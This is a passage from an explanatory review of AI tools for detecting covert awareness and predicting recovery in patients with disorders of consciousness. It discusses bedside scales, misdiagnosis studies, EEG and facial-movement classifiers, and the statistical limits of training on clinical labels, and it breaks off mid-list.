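# AI decision support for patients with disorders of consciousness

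## The patients, the decisions and what AI tools are asked to do

A disorder of consciousness is a lasting loss or reduction of wakefulness or awareness after brain injury. The injury may come from a blow to the head, a stroke, a cardiac arrest that starves the brain of oxygen, an infection or a poisoning. The term covers coma, the vegetative state and the minimally conscious state. Patients in these states cannot reliably speak or signal, so doctors have to judge whether they are aware. Doctors and relatives then base treatment decisions partly on that judgement. Software that learns from data, mostly recordings of brain activity, now supplies some of the evidence, though none of it measures awareness directly.

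Nobody has a good count of patients with disorders of consciousness. *Disorders of consciousness diagnosis, interventions, and prognostication for the intensivist* (Bodien, Busl and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 survey that estimated 135 new cases of coma per 100,000 people a year in the United Kingdom and 258 in the United States. The survey defined coma broadly and relied on respondents' memories of the patients.

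### Wakefulness, awareness and the clinical states

Neurologists divide consciousness into wakefulness and awareness. Wakefulness shows as open eyes and some readiness to move. The Royal College of Physicians' UK national guideline, *Prolonged disorders of consciousness following sudden onset brain injury* (2020), defines awareness as having, or being able to have, experience of any kind. The two don't always occur together. A dreaming sleeper may be aware without being awake (Young, Bodien and colleagues, *The neuroethics of disorders of consciousness*, 2021), while a patient in the vegetative state is awake but gives no sign of awareness. Examiners can see wakefulness, but no single clinical sign or laboratory test establishes awareness, so clinicians infer it from behaviour that suggests perception or intention.

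| Condition | Awake? | What an examiner finds |
|---|---|---|
| Coma | No | Eyes closed, no sleep-wake cycle, reflexes at most; nothing rouses the patient |
| Vegetative state | Yes | Eyes open at times, sleep-wake cycles, reflexes, no behavioural sign of awareness |
| Minimally conscious state minus | Yes | Inconsistent but reproducible signs without language, such as eyes that follow an object or a hand that moves to the site of pain |
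| Minimally conscious state plus | Yes | Inconsistent but reproducible signs with language: the patient follows a command or says an intelligible word |
| Locked-in syndrome (not a disorder of consciousness) | Yes | Near-total paralysis with full consciousness; most patients can communicate by moving their eyes or eyelids |
| Brain death (not a disorder of consciousness) | No | No brainstem reflexes and no attempt to breathe |

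Few survivors stay in coma for more than ten to thirty days. Most open their eyes, and if nothing else changes, they are in the vegetative state, which many neurologists now call unresponsive wakefulness syndrome because "vegetative" sounds like an insult. Some progress to the minimally conscious state, which they leave once they can answer yes-or-no questions accurately or use an object, such as a cup, for its purpose. Others stay at one stage for the rest of their lives. Under the Royal College's guideline, a disorder is prolonged after four weeks. Patients' responsiveness also fluctuates over minutes, hours or days, so a single examination may take place when a patient is less responsive than usual.

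Locked-in syndrome is the most dangerous of these conditions to mistake for another, because the patient is paralysed but conscious. The diagnosis can take months, and in rare cases years, according to Springer Nature Communities' *Advancing the detection of hidden awareness following severe brain injury*. At the other extreme, a brain-dead patient has permanently lost all brainstem function, including the drive to breathe, and the body fails soon after staff remove the ventilator. Patients in a vegetative or minimally conscious state usually breathe on their own and can live for years.

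Intensive care staff often use the word "coma" more loosely, for anyone who scores 3 to 8 on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a quick rating of eye, speech and movement responses designed to grade the severity of head injuries. Bodien and colleagues note that this range includes patients who track objects with their eyes and even some who obey commands. Studies of AI tools have the same problem. For example, Cheng, Swarna and colleagues enrolled "comatose" patients by an initial score of 8 or less in *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* (2025). When a tool finds a response in such a patient, a fuller examination, such as the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised (CRS-R), might have placed that patient in the minimally conscious state.

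### A test finding and the state inferred from it

All the definitions in the table are based on behaviour, but a patient may understand a command without being able to carry it out. Researchers therefore give commands while recording brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which maps blood flow, or electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Patients have cognitive motor dissociation if their brain activity follows commands but their behaviour does not. In the largest study, about a quarter of the patients tested had this result.

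Covert awareness is awareness that bedside examination does not reveal. Clinicians infer it rather than observe it, usually from a finding of cognitive motor dissociation. This inference can be wrong. The test may register a response that did not happen, and Young and colleagues describe the link between particular brain responses and felt experience as poorly understood. An aware patient can also fail the test, for example because they are deaf or because the injury has destroyed their ability to understand speech.

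Much of the literature does not distinguish between a positive scan and awareness. A trauma review from June 2026, *Updates in Management of Acute Disorders of Consciousness After Traumatic Injury*, treats cognitive motor dissociation, covert consciousness and covert awareness as overlapping terms for a patient who is aware. Under that usage, a patient with a positive scan is aware by definition, which leaves no room to question whether the scan shows awareness.

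Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus on covert awareness*, used a Delphi study to try to find out which vocabulary specialists would accept, after an earlier review had found 25 different labels. In a Delphi study, experts rate statements, the organisers reword the ones that fail, and the experts rate again. Of the 300 specialists contacted, 96 took part and 75 completed both rounds. About half of the panel came from Europe and the UK, and a third from the United States. A statement reached consensus only if its median score was 5 out of 5, the middle half of its scores lay within one point of each other, and at least 75% of respondents gave it a 4 or a 5.

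In the first round, 5 of 16 statements about definitions passed, but no name did. In the second, 11 of 16 passed, and so did one name, "covert awareness", with 87% agreement at the end of the survey, compared with 73% for "cognitive motor dissociation". The accepted definition covers patients with a disorder of consciousness who cannot communicate by speech or gesture but may be able to follow commands or communicate by changing their brain activity. The experts objected that the definition of "cognitive motor dissociation" could fit unrelated conditions such as locked-in syndrome, and that the name implies cognition is intact when nobody knows whether it is.

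The second complaint is a good one, but the winning term has a similar fault because it asserts awareness, while the agreed definition describes only what a patient may be able to do in a test. The result is also weaker than the percentages suggest. The survey gave every participant a link to a review led by Schnakers that already had "covert awareness" in its title. American respondents did not reach consensus on two of the definition's statements, and families had no vote.

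Two weeks after the study appeared, Aubinet, Claassen and colleagues (2025) proposed the term "covert consciousness" instead, in a paper of that title, to be accompanied by qualifiers and counselling. Their category is broader because it also includes patients whose brains give a complex electrical response to a magnetic pulse. That test involves no command, so a patient can be covertly conscious, as they use the term, without ever having followed an instruction.

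### The decisions, in order of time

Decisions about pain relief and talking to the patient come first, within hours, and neither has to wait for a test. In *Can she hear me?*, Hawkins (2026), a palliative-care specialist, writes that families regularly ask whether the patient hears them or is suffering. In *The Meaning of Pain in the Clinical Management of Patients*, Contrada, Morone and colleagues (2026) distinguish nociception, the nervous system's detection of damage, from pain, which is felt. A brain response to a harmful stimulus shows nociception but does not prove that the patient feels pain. Still, they find that clinicians often undertreat pain in these patients, whose possible causes of pain include fractures, surgical wounds and catheters early on, and stiffened joints and pressure sores later.

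Hawkins draws on Matthew Braddock's idea of "precautionary personhood" to argue that carers should presume an unresponsive patient is aware, whatever a scan shows, because nobody can be sure that the patient is unaware, and treating an aware person as absent is a worse wrong than treating an unaware one as present. This argument is persuasive for talking to the patient, which takes almost no effort. It is less decisive for strong drugs, because opioids sedate, and sedation can hide the behaviour that doctors are looking for. It also does not settle whether to prolong life, since an aware patient may be suffering, or may have said beforehand that such a life would be unacceptable.

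Withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment means stopping ventilation or other support, after which staff expect the patient to die. Bodien and colleagues report that 30% to 80% of these decisions are made within 72 hours of the injury, with wide variation between and within countries. McDonough (2026), in *The Covert Consciousness Dilemma*, cites research attributing 70% of intensive-care deaths from traumatic brain injury to withdrawal. In those first days, sedatives, seizures and infection can all mask a patient's abilities, and several professional guidelines warn against deciding so soon on prognosis alone. If the patient dies after withdrawal, nobody can check whether the prognosis was right. However, a patient who survives because the family waited may be left in a condition that he or she had always rejected, and relatives may have to provide years of care.

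Survivors who remain unresponsive tend not to meet the entry criteria of rehabilitation units, McDonough writes, and usually go to long-term care, where they have little access to treatments that might help. Patients can receive very little therapy in hospital too. One patient's wife told Bodien and colleagues of 15 to 30 minutes a week during four weeks in intensive care. Patients excluded from rehabilitation can miss treatment that would help them. In a large randomised trial in patients one to four months after traumatic injury, four weeks of the drug amantadine sped up behavioural recovery. A test result that showed a hidden response could in principle help a patient get admitted to rehabilitation.

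Months or years later, the only remaining life support may be a feeding tube, and the decision is then whether to stop artificial nutrition and hydration. In Britain in 2013, a court's ruling could depend on whether the patient was in a vegetative or a minimally conscious state. By 2020, according to the Royal College of Physicians, the law no longer required doctors to distinguish between the two, and such cases no longer went to court automatically. The decision now depends on the patient's best interests, including their likely wishes. The degree of awareness still matters because it affects how much pleasure or distress the patient can have. Time since injury predicts recovery less reliably than doctors once thought. Young and colleagues describe a group of 50 patients who entered rehabilitation in a vegetative state, 20% of whom regained responsiveness only after more than a year, and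 specialists have dropped the label "permanent".

### Three jobs for AI

The most direct task for an AI tool is to detect a response that an examiner cannot see. A Columbia University team led by the neurologist Jan Claassen played a beeping tone through headphones to 41 unresponsive patients a few days after admission, and asked them to change its frequency by trying to open and close their hands. A program analysed their EEG in real time and adjusted the tone accordingly. About one in three patients succeeded, according to Healthcare in Europe's *BCI could help comatose patients communicate* (2026), including everyone in whom a separate examination had found cognitive motor dissociation. If some of the patients who succeeded had not been identified by that examination, the new task may be more sensitive, or it may be easier to pass by chance. The published summary does not show which.

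Other software classifies the patient's state. *Neural Network Tracks Consciousness in Brain Injuries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a neural network trained on 4,611 EEG power spectra, graphs of how strong the brain's rhythms are at each frequency. Experts had sorted these by hand into four patterns, labelled A to D, that reflect how well the cortex and the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, are working together. The network matched the experts' accuracy, and the researchers then used it to follow one intensive-care patient continuously. It reproduces an expert's reading of a graph, and Bodien and colleagues say that the four patterns help to group patients but do not give a diagnosis. The network therefore cannot by itself tell a vegetative from a minimally conscious state.

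Of the tasks given to AI tools, predicting recovery bears most directly on the decision about withdrawal. In 2019 Claassen's team used machine learning to look for responses to commands in the EEGs of unresponsive patients in intensive care, and followed the patients for a year. Of the 16 who showed such responses, known as cognitive motor dissociation, 7 (44%) reached functional independence, which Hawkins explains as managing without a caregiver for at least eight hours a day. Of the 84 who did not, 12 (14%) reached it. Although the difference between the groups is large, the finding is a weak guide to any one person's recovery, since most patients with it did not become independent and some without it did. At least two later studies of acute traumatic brain injury found no link between the finding and the outcome. The designers of the established statistical models for such injuries meant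 them mainly for adjusting comparisons in clinical trials, not for bedside decisions.

### Sensitivity, specificity and base rate

A tool for detecting hidden responses can lead staff to judge that a patient is responding to commands when the patient is not (a misattributed response), or it can fail to detect that a patient is responding (a missed response). Sensitivity is the share of responding patients who test positive, and specificity is the share of non-responding patients who test negative. The base rate is the share of all tested patients who are responding, regardless of their test results.

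Rough values exist for sensitivity and specificity. McDonough reports that 69 of 112 patients who could follow commands at the bedside failed the fMRI and EEG tests, a sensitivity of about 40%. For specificity, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, ran ten published EEG analyses on recordings in which no one had given a command, so every positive was false. In their main patient group, seven of the ten analyses produced positive results for at most 6.9% of patients, so 95% is a reasonable specificity for such an analysis. These figures come from different tests and different patients, and nobody knows the true base rate. The table uses 20 in 100 only to show the arithmetic.

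| 100 imaginary patients | Truly responding | Not responding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 8 | 4 (misattributed) | 12 |
| Test negative | 12 (missed) | 76 | 88 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the 100 patients, 12 test positive, and eight of those 12 are responding. A positive result is therefore right only two times in three, even though the test's specificity is 95%. A negative result is even less informative. Of the 88 patients who test negative, 12 are responding, so a family learns very little from a negative result, which lowers the chance that the patient is responding only from 20% to about 14%.

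The other three analyses that Gorenshtein and colleagues ran called between 14% and 23% of patients positive. A specificity of 80% gives a false positive rate of 20%, which is within that range. At that specificity, the misattributed responses in the table rise from 4 to 16, and only one positive in three is correct. The base rate matters just as much. If staff used the original test, with its specificity of 95%, on a group in which only 5 patients in 100 were responding, it would find 2 of them and wrongly identify about 5 others, so most of its positive results would be wrong.

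## What bedside scales measure and what they miss

What doctors find at the bedside depends on which behaviours they look for and for how long. Most hospital staff use quick scales because they have to check patients often and notice within minutes if someone is getting worse. These scales are poor at detecting awareness. The longer examination that specialists prefer is better, but it also misses some aware patients. Its errors also matter for AI, because developers usually train their tools on examiners' diagnoses.

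### The quick scales

The Glasgow Coma Scale gives 1 to 4 points for eye opening, 1 to 5 for speech and 1 to 6 for movement, so totals run from 3 to 15. Patients get 2 points for opening their eyes only when hurt, 3 for opening them to a voice and 4 for opening them unprompted. Obeying a command earns the full 6 points for movement. The scale therefore registers clear command-following but misses subtler signs. A patient who watches a visitor cross the room gets the same 4 points for eye opening as one who stares at the ceiling. A breathing tube also makes speech impossible, so one of the three parts can't be properly scored.

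The FOUR score (Full Outline of UnResponsiveness) partly fixes this. It drops speech and rates eye responses, movement, brainstem reflexes and breathing from 0 to 4 each. The top grade for eye responses covers both eye tracking and blinking on command, so the score alone does not show which the patient did. *Updates in Management of Acute Disorders of Consciousness After Traumatic Injury* considers both scales insufficient for detecting subtle signs of consciousness in intensive care. It still recommends the Glasgow scale for the first hours after an injury, when staff repeat it at least hourly and treat even a one-point drop in the movement score as a warning.

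### The Coma Recovery Scale-Revised

The CRS-R takes much longer, about 25 to 50 minutes for a specialist. It has 23 items on six subscales. On each, the examiner looks for the most complex response the patient can give, and the lowest items are reflexes. The table sorts the items of five subscales by what they mean for the diagnosis, following the list in Boltzmann, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), *The influence of the CRS-R score on functional outcome*. The sixth subscale, arousal (0 to 3), measures how easily the patient wakes and pays attention, and is not enough by itself to establish the minimally conscious state.

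| Subscale | No sign of awareness | Minimally conscious minus | Minimally conscious plus | Emerged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory (0–4) | Startles; turns towards a sound | – | Follows a command, reproducibly or consistently | – |
| Visual (0–5) | Startles | Fixes on an object, follows it or reaches for it | Recognises objects | – |
| Motor (0–6) | Abnormal posture; pulls away from pain | Moves a hand to the site of pain; handles an object; makes a familiar automatic movement | – | Uses objects for their purpose |
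| Mouth and speech (0–3) | Reflex mouth movements; sounds | – | Says an intelligible word | – |
| Communication (0–2) | None | – | Answers intentionally but unreliably | Answers accurately |

A single response that indicates minimal consciousness is enough to diagnose the minimally conscious state. Examiners diagnose the vegetative state only when they find no such response, so *Questioning the dichotomy between vegetative state and minimally conscious state* describes the vegetative diagnosis as resting entirely on negative evidence.

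The total score, from 0 to 23, is not enough to determine the diagnosis. Boltzmann and colleagues point out that patients with totals between 7 and 9 may be in either the vegetative or the minimally conscious state. The scale also cannot distinguish coma from the vegetative state. In their sample of 327 rehabilitation patients, 141 were classified as vegetative on the scale, but hospital records showed that the attending doctors considered 40 of these patients comatose.

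To see how this works, imagine a woman ten weeks after a car crash. An examiner tests her three times in one week.

| Subscale | Monday afternoon | Tuesday morning | Thursday morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory | 2: turns her eyes to a sound; squeezes a hand on 1 of 4 requests | 1: startles | 3: squeezes a hand on 3 of 4 requests |
| Visual | 1: startles | 3: follows a moving mirror | 3: follows a moving mirror |
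| Motor | 2: pulls away from pain | 2: same | 2: same |
| Mouth and speech | 1: reflex movements | 1: same | 1: same |
| Communication | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arousal | 2: eyes open unprompted | 1: eyes open when stimulated | 2: eyes open unprompted |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 11 |
| Diagnosis | Vegetative state | Minimally conscious minus | Minimally conscious plus |

On Monday and Tuesday she has the same total score but different diagnoses, because following the mirror counts as a sign of awareness and turning towards a sound does not. Her single squeeze on Monday does not count as following a command. Patients also move for no reason, so the scale requires a response on at least three of four trials. Her diagnosis for the week is the best of the three.

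### Why examiners repeat it

The evidence for repeating the examination comes mainly from a Belgian study by Wannez, Heine and colleagues (2017), *The Repetition of Behavioral Assessments in Diagnosis of Disorders of Consciousness*. They examined 123 patients with long-standing disorders at least six times within ten days, and took the highest diagnosis from six examinations as the reference. After one examination, 36% of patients had a lower diagnosis than the reference, falling to 24% after two, 17% after three, 9% after four and 5% after five. Of the 62 patients who seemed vegetative at first, 22 turned out to be minimally conscious, and 16 of those could follow commands. They recommend at least five examinations within a short period, such as two weeks.

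Recovery during the study does not explain the change, since each of the six examinations, taken alone, misdiagnosed 31% to 37% of patients. But the reference is imperfect. The error rate had to reach zero at the sixth examination because the sixth completed the reference, and a seventh raised the diagnosis of two of the 58 patients who had one. Six examinations also give a patient six chances to pass by accident. Wannez and colleagues checked for this by separately analysing the 100 patients who had reached their best diagnosis at least twice, and the number of examinations still made a difference. The remaining 23 reached it only once, and the study cannot show which of them were having a good day and which happened to move at the right moment.

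Trained examiners tend to agree with one another. *Clinical Validation of the SECONDs Tool for Evaluating Disorders of Consciousness* lists agreement statistics for translated versions of the CRS-R that range from 0.72 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect. Such agreement shows that two people saw the same behaviour, but they may still have drawn the wrong conclusion about awareness.

Five long examinations are difficult for a busy ward to carry out, and shorter versions now exist. SECONDs keeps the five most common signs of the minimally conscious state, along with items on arousal and communication. The CRSR-FAST, designed for intensive care, keeps only the items that distinguish conscious from unconscious patients.

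### The 2009 comparison

The most quoted figure on misdiagnosis comes from Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues (2009), *Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state*. Between October 2005 and January 2007, they enrolled 103 patients in Belgian intensive care units, neurology wards and rehabilitation centres. Each patient's clinical team first sought a consensus diagnosis based on its daily observations. If any member disagreed, the diagnosis was recorded as uncertain. One of two experienced researchers then examined the patient once with the CRS-R.

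The researchers found signs of awareness in 18 (41%) of the 44 patients the teams had unanimously judged to be vegetative. Eight of the 18 showed only a purposeful eye movement, four showed only a response to a spoken command, and four showed several signs. The teams had also judged 41 patients to be minimally conscious, but four of them had already emerged from that state. Another 18 patients had an uncertain diagnosis, and 16 of them showed signs of awareness.

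This is good evidence that experienced staff who watch a patient every day can miss behaviour that a structured examination brings out. The exact percentage is much less certain. With only 44 patients, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 56%. The researchers knew each team's diagnosis before they started, which may have made them more inclined to see a response, although the scale's rules about repeating a response limit this bias. Three of the 18 patients only fixed their eyes on an object, the least demanding visual sign, and without them the figure would be 34%. On the other hand, a single examination probably missed some patients.

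The study also reported that errors were significantly more common in long-standing cases (14 of 29) than in recent ones (4 of 15). A standard chi-square test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.17, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

A later study from Hangzhou suggests that misdiagnosis persists. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *The misdiagnosis of prolonged disorders of consciousness by a clinical consensus*, re-examined 89 patients whom clinicians considered vegetative. One CRS-R examination identified 22 of them (25%) as minimally conscious, and five or more examinations raised the total to 34 (38%).

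Both studies compared the CRS-R with clinicians' overall judgement. Some sources, including *Updates in Management of Acute Disorders of Consciousness After Traumatic Injury*, cite the 40% figure as the error rate of the Glasgow Coma Scale, but neither study tested that scale on its own. Neither study provides evidence about patients who are aware but fail every item of the CRS-R.

### Why an aware patient may show nothing

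Paralysis is the most obvious reason the scale can miss consciousness, because every sign on it requires some movement, if only of the eyes. *Conscious While Being Considered in an Unresponsive Wakefulness Syndrome for 20 Years* describes a patient who kept a vegetative diagnosis for two decades, in part because they had moved early into long-term care.

Aphasia, the loss of language through brain damage, can have the same effect even if the patient moves freely, because someone who does not understand "squeeze my hand" will not squeeze. Aubinet, Gillet and Regnier (2025), in *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury*, cite a study in which half of a group of fully conscious patients with global aphasia, which affects both speech and understanding, scored as minimally conscious on the CRS-R. In patients who do have a disorder of consciousness, aphasia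 removes most of the "plus" signs, so the examiner has to rely on eye movements and responses to objects or pain.

A deaf patient cannot hear commands, and a blind patient cannot show the visual signs, which the Belgian teams had missed most often. Sedatives suppress all responses. The Belgian researchers accepted only patients who had been off sedation for 24 hours, and the Hangzhou group required 72, but doctors in intensive care often cannot stop the drugs for that long. Responsiveness also fluctuates, as it did in the imaginary patient. *Clinical application of recommendations for neurobehavioral assessment in disorders of consciousness* (Murtaugh and Shapiro Rosenbaum, 2023) adds that the patient's surroundings can distort an examination.

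Repeating the examination helps with fluctuation, and with sedation if the dose changes, but a patient who is paralysed or deaf will fail in the same way each time. In their *CRSR-FAST Administration and Scoring Manual*, Bodien and Giacino provide codes for a test that the examiner could not complete because of sensory loss, aphasia, a physical limitation such as a fracture, or a language barrier. A reader who sees the code knows that the missing response is not evidence of unawareness, but cannot learn this from the word "vegetative" alone.

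### SeeMe: movements too small to see

Some patients may be moving on command, but too slightly for an examiner to notice. Cheng and colleagues built SeeMe to look for such movements in the face. They enrolled 37 patients with acute brain injuries, most of them traumatic, at Stony Brook University Hospital in New York, along with 16 healthy volunteers. Each patient heard three commands through headphones: "open your eyes", "stick out your tongue" and "show me a smile". Each recording began with a minute of rest, followed by one command played ten times, 30 to 45 seconds apart. A camera at the end of the bed filmed the face, and software tracked individual pores to within about 0.2 millimetres. A recording counted as positive if the relevant part of the face moved after at least three of the ten commands.

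SeeMe found eye responses in 30 of 36 patients, and clinicians found eye opening in 25. In the 24 patients in whom both methods found it, SeeMe did so an average of 4.1 days earlier (day 9.1 after the injury, versus day 13.2 for clinicians). For mouth movements the lead was 8.3 days, but that comparison included only seven patients. The timing varied a lot between patients. Of the 30 who responded on SeeMe, 16 did so before clinicians noticed anything, 11 on the same day and 3 later.

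The eye result is also limited evidence of awareness. The clinical comparison was the Glasgow scale's eye score, which a patient can raise by opening their eyes to any voice or spontaneously. The CRS-R counts eye opening as a sign of arousal, not awareness. The mouth commands are a better test of command-following, but breathing equipment often hid the mouth, so only 17 patients had usable recordings. SeeMe found responses in 16 of them.

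As one of several checks on their results, Cheng and colleagues had two medical students watch the same videos without knowing SeeMe's output or the patients' scores. On average, the students saw a response to 2.8 of 10 commands, while SeeMe registered a response to 5.4. The difference could mean that SeeMe picks up movements too small for the eye to see, or that it is too easily triggered. The students agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

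The team then ran a better check, which tested whether the movement matched the command. It trained a neural network to identify, from the facial movement alone, which of the three commands the patient had just heard. The network was right for 81% of eye commands, 47% of smile commands and 37% of tongue commands, and 65% overall. Choosing at random among three commands would give 33%, so the tongue result is close to chance. The overall figure is also unimpressive, because about 58% of the usable videos were of the eye command. If the test data had the same mix, a program that always chose "eyes" would have scored about 58%. The team also split its data at random, and unless it kept each patient's recordings together, the network may have partly learned to recognise individual faces.

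The three-in-ten rule could also produce false positives. If a patient's eyelids move enough to count on one trial in ten, for reasons unrelated to the command, and the trials are independent, about 7% of that patient's recordings will be positive. The study had nearly seven usable eye recordings per patient and dated detection from the first positive one. Over seven recordings, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%, rising above 90% if stray movements occur on two trials in ten. The real rate of stray movements may be lower, since the software also compares each movement with the patient's baseline, but Cheng and colleagues leave formal measures of sensitivity and specificity to later work.

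Five patients responded on SeeMe but never followed an examiner's command during the study. Three of them regained consciousness before leaving hospital. The other two did not, and the researchers accept that their responses may have been false positives. They also warn against taking a negative result as a sign that a patient will not recover. Staff paused sedation for only 15 to 30 minutes before a session, and only when it was safe, so some patients may have been too sedated to respond.

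### When the diagnosis becomes a training label

A classifier is a program that learns to sort cases into categories from examples people have already sorted. For disorders of consciousness, the examples are patients' brain recordings, and the category, or label, usually comes from the CRS-R. If the CRS-R gives the wrong diagnosis, the label is also wrong.

The largest recent example, from the Paris Brain Institute and its partners, is *Multimodal multicentre investigation of diagnostic and prognostic markers in disorders of consciousness* (Manasova, Belloli and colleagues, 2026), which used data from 326 patients in Paris, 54 in Germany and 30 in Italy. According to the preprint, *Integrative Electrophysiology and Neuroimaging Approach in Assessing Disorders of Consciousness* (2024), the researchers labelled each patient by the best CRS-R result from a stay of typically about a week. Of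 the Paris patients, 153 were labelled vegetative and 173 minimally conscious.

The team trained a separate model on each of six kinds of recording: EEG at rest, EEG during a listening task, functional MRI, structural MRI, diffusion MRI (which shows the brain's wiring) and PET (which shows how much sugar brain tissue consumes). Few patients had all six. Each model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, and another random forest merged the models' outputs into one probability.

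Results are given as balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for the two groups, where 0.5 is chance. PET reached 0.73, diffusion MRI and task EEG 0.69, resting EEG 0.66, functional MRI 0.63 and structural MRI 0.51. Accuracy rose with the number of tests and passed 0.83 for the few patients who had five. Models trained in Paris did not always work elsewhere. Task EEG scored 0.75 in Italy and 0.62 in Germany, while resting EEG fell to chance in Germany.

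The team also trained models to predict whether a patient would improve within two years, excluding patients whose doctors had limited life-sustaining treatment. Diffusion MRI performed best, scoring 0.74, while both kinds of EEG were near chance.

All the diagnostic figures measure agreement with the CRS-R. Suppose examiners label 50 patients vegetative and 50 minimally conscious, but 10 of the "vegetative" patients are covertly aware. One imaginary classifier reproduces the examiners' labels exactly, and another detects awareness without error.

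| Imaginary classifier | Agrees with the label | Right about awareness | Aware patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the CRS-R | 100 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 10 |
| Detects awareness | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 |

A developer who chose between them by accuracy would pick the first, which misses every patient the tool was supposed to find. The second would score ten points lower because its correct detections would count as errors. With a real classifier, nobody knows how many of the disagreements with the bedside diagnosis are correct detections, so the apparent errors behind a balanced accuracy of 0.73 could include some correct detections among a larger number of real mistakes. EEG and fMRI tests of command-following can identify only some of these patients.

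Manasova and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers trained on behavioural labels may overlook patients who are conscious but unresponsive, which they call a "circularity problem". They argue that such models tolerate some wrong labels if they have enough data. This is true of random errors, such as those from examining a patient on a bad day, and using the best result from a week already removes some of these. The argument is much less convincing for errors caused by paralysis, deafness or aphasia. If examiners regularly label aware, paralysed patients as vegetative, more data will only train the model to do the same.

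The way researchers select and label patients can add to the problem. *Diagnosis of disorders of consciousness using nonlinear feature derived EEG topographic maps* describes a deep-learning model that sorts patients into the same two categories. Its developers trained it on 76 patients and tested it on 28, of whom only 11 were minimally conscious, so a single patient changes the success rate for that group by nine percentage points. They excluded four patients because of severe spasticity, a muscle stiffness that can also hide a response at the bedside. In *Stimulation-related modifications of evolving functional brain networks in unresponsive wakefulness*, researchers labeled patients by total score, dividing the two states at 8 to keep the statistics simple in a small group. Under that rule, the imaginary woman would have received the same label on Monday and Tuesday, although she followed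 the mirror on only one day.

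## When a brain response is evidence of awareness

In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues placed a woman in a vegetative state in an fMRI scanner and asked her to imagine playing tennis and, at other times, walking through the rooms of her house. She made no visible response, but according to Hawkins, the areas of her brain that became active were indistinguishable from those of healthy volunteers given the same instructions. Owen's team concluded that she had understood the requests, had chosen to cooperate and was aware.

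The team picked these tasks because each produces a distinct pattern of brain activity in healthy people. Imagining playing tennis activates areas that plan movement, and imagining walking through the house activates areas used for navigation. The neuropsychologist Joseph Giacino told Harvard Medicine that the brain acts the same way when a person imagines doing something as when they do it. Researchers can therefore give someone who cannot move commands to follow in their imagination.

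### Active, passive and resting tests

The tennis scan was an active test, in which researchers ask the patient to do something. In a passive test, they play sounds or speech without giving the patient a task. Researchers can also record brain activity at rest, or stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and measure the reaction.

| Kind of test | Example | What a positive result can show | Main limit |
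|---|---|---|---|
| Active | "Imagine playing tennis"; "open and close your hand" | The brain responds to commands | The patient needs hearing, language, attention and willingness |
| Passive | A story or a series of tones | The brain registers sounds, patterns or meaning | Some of this processing happens without awareness |
| Resting | EEG rhythms; sugar consumption on a PET scan | The brain resembles those of conscious people | The link holds better for groups than for one patient |
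| Stimulation | A magnetic pulse followed by EEG | The brain can produce complex, widespread activity | The result gives no clue to what the patient is experiencing |

Passive tests use sounds ranging from simple clicks to whole stories. In the "local-global" test, the patient hears short runs of tones. Sometimes the last tone in a run differs from those before it, which the brain can register without awareness. At other times a whole run differs from the runs before it, which the brain can register only by tracking a pattern for much longer. Rohaut, Eliseyev and Claassen (2019), in *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients*, report that detecting the longer pattern is closely associated with consciousness, although specialists still debate what the resulting brain signal means.

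A newer passive test uses GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate how unexpected each word in an audiobook is, given the words before it. In *Leveraging meaning-induced neural dynamics to detect covert cognition via EEG* (2025), Alkhoury, O'Sullivan and colleagues played children's audiobooks to two adolescents whose CRS-R results were consistent with the vegetative state, and checked whether the EEG tracked these values. As a control, they shuffled the values among the words 1,000 times and repeated the analysis. The real values predicted the EEG better than nearly all the shuffled ones (p = 0.0175 for one patient and 0.0035 for the other).

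This test is much less demanding for a patient than imagining movement for minutes. However, unexpected words also tend to be longer and rarer, and shuffling breaks those links too, so part of the result could reflect sound or familiarity instead of meaning. Both adolescents had already responded to commands in earlier brain tests, so the study shows that the method can work in such patients, but not how it performs in patients who fail the active tests.

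Stimulation tests do not require the patient to understand language. A magnetic coil held against the head sends a pulse into the cortex, and EEG records how the activity spreads. During dreamless sleep or deep anaesthesia, the response tends to be brief or uniform, whereas in waking people it spreads and varies between areas. To calculate the perturbational complexity index, software marks where and when the response rises above the background, then measures how much the resulting grid can be compressed. The more varied the grid, the less it compresses and the higher the score. Rohaut and colleagues describe the index as highly accurate across sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury. Researchers set its scale using people who could later describe what they had experienced, so applying it to an unresponsive patient assumes that the same scale holds for a badly damaged brain.

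Rohaut and colleagues consider command-following the most direct and convincing evidence of covert awareness. They trust resting measures less, partly because developers train the classifiers for these measures on bedside diagnoses. Passive tests can still be useful for prognosis. In *Covert Speech Comprehension Predicts Recovery From Acute Unresponsive States*, Sokoliuk, Degano and colleagues found that brain signs of speech comprehension helped to predict recovery. These signs could do so whether or not the patients were aware at the time.

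The share of patients who test positive is surprisingly similar for active and passive tests. In *Detection of Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, Gorenshtein, Leibovitch and Young pooled 94 studies of 2,652 patients and found positive results in 31.5% on active tests and 35.0% on passive ones. If both kinds worked well, many more patients should pass the passive tests, which require less of them. The pooled studies tested different patients and used different criteria for a positive result, and those with stricter criteria found fewer positives. The rates therefore depend partly on the criteria and should not be read as counts of aware patients.

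### Training a classifier on one patient

Owen's method needs a scanner, and moving an intensive-care patient to one is risky. Claassen's 2019 study used EEG at the bedside instead. The analysis has five steps.

1. A recorded voice tells the patient to "keep opening and closing your right hand" and then to "stop opening and closing your right hand", with equivalent commands for the left. There are six blocks of eight trials.
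2. Software measures the strength of the brain's rhythms, at each electrode and in several frequency bands, in the seconds after each command.
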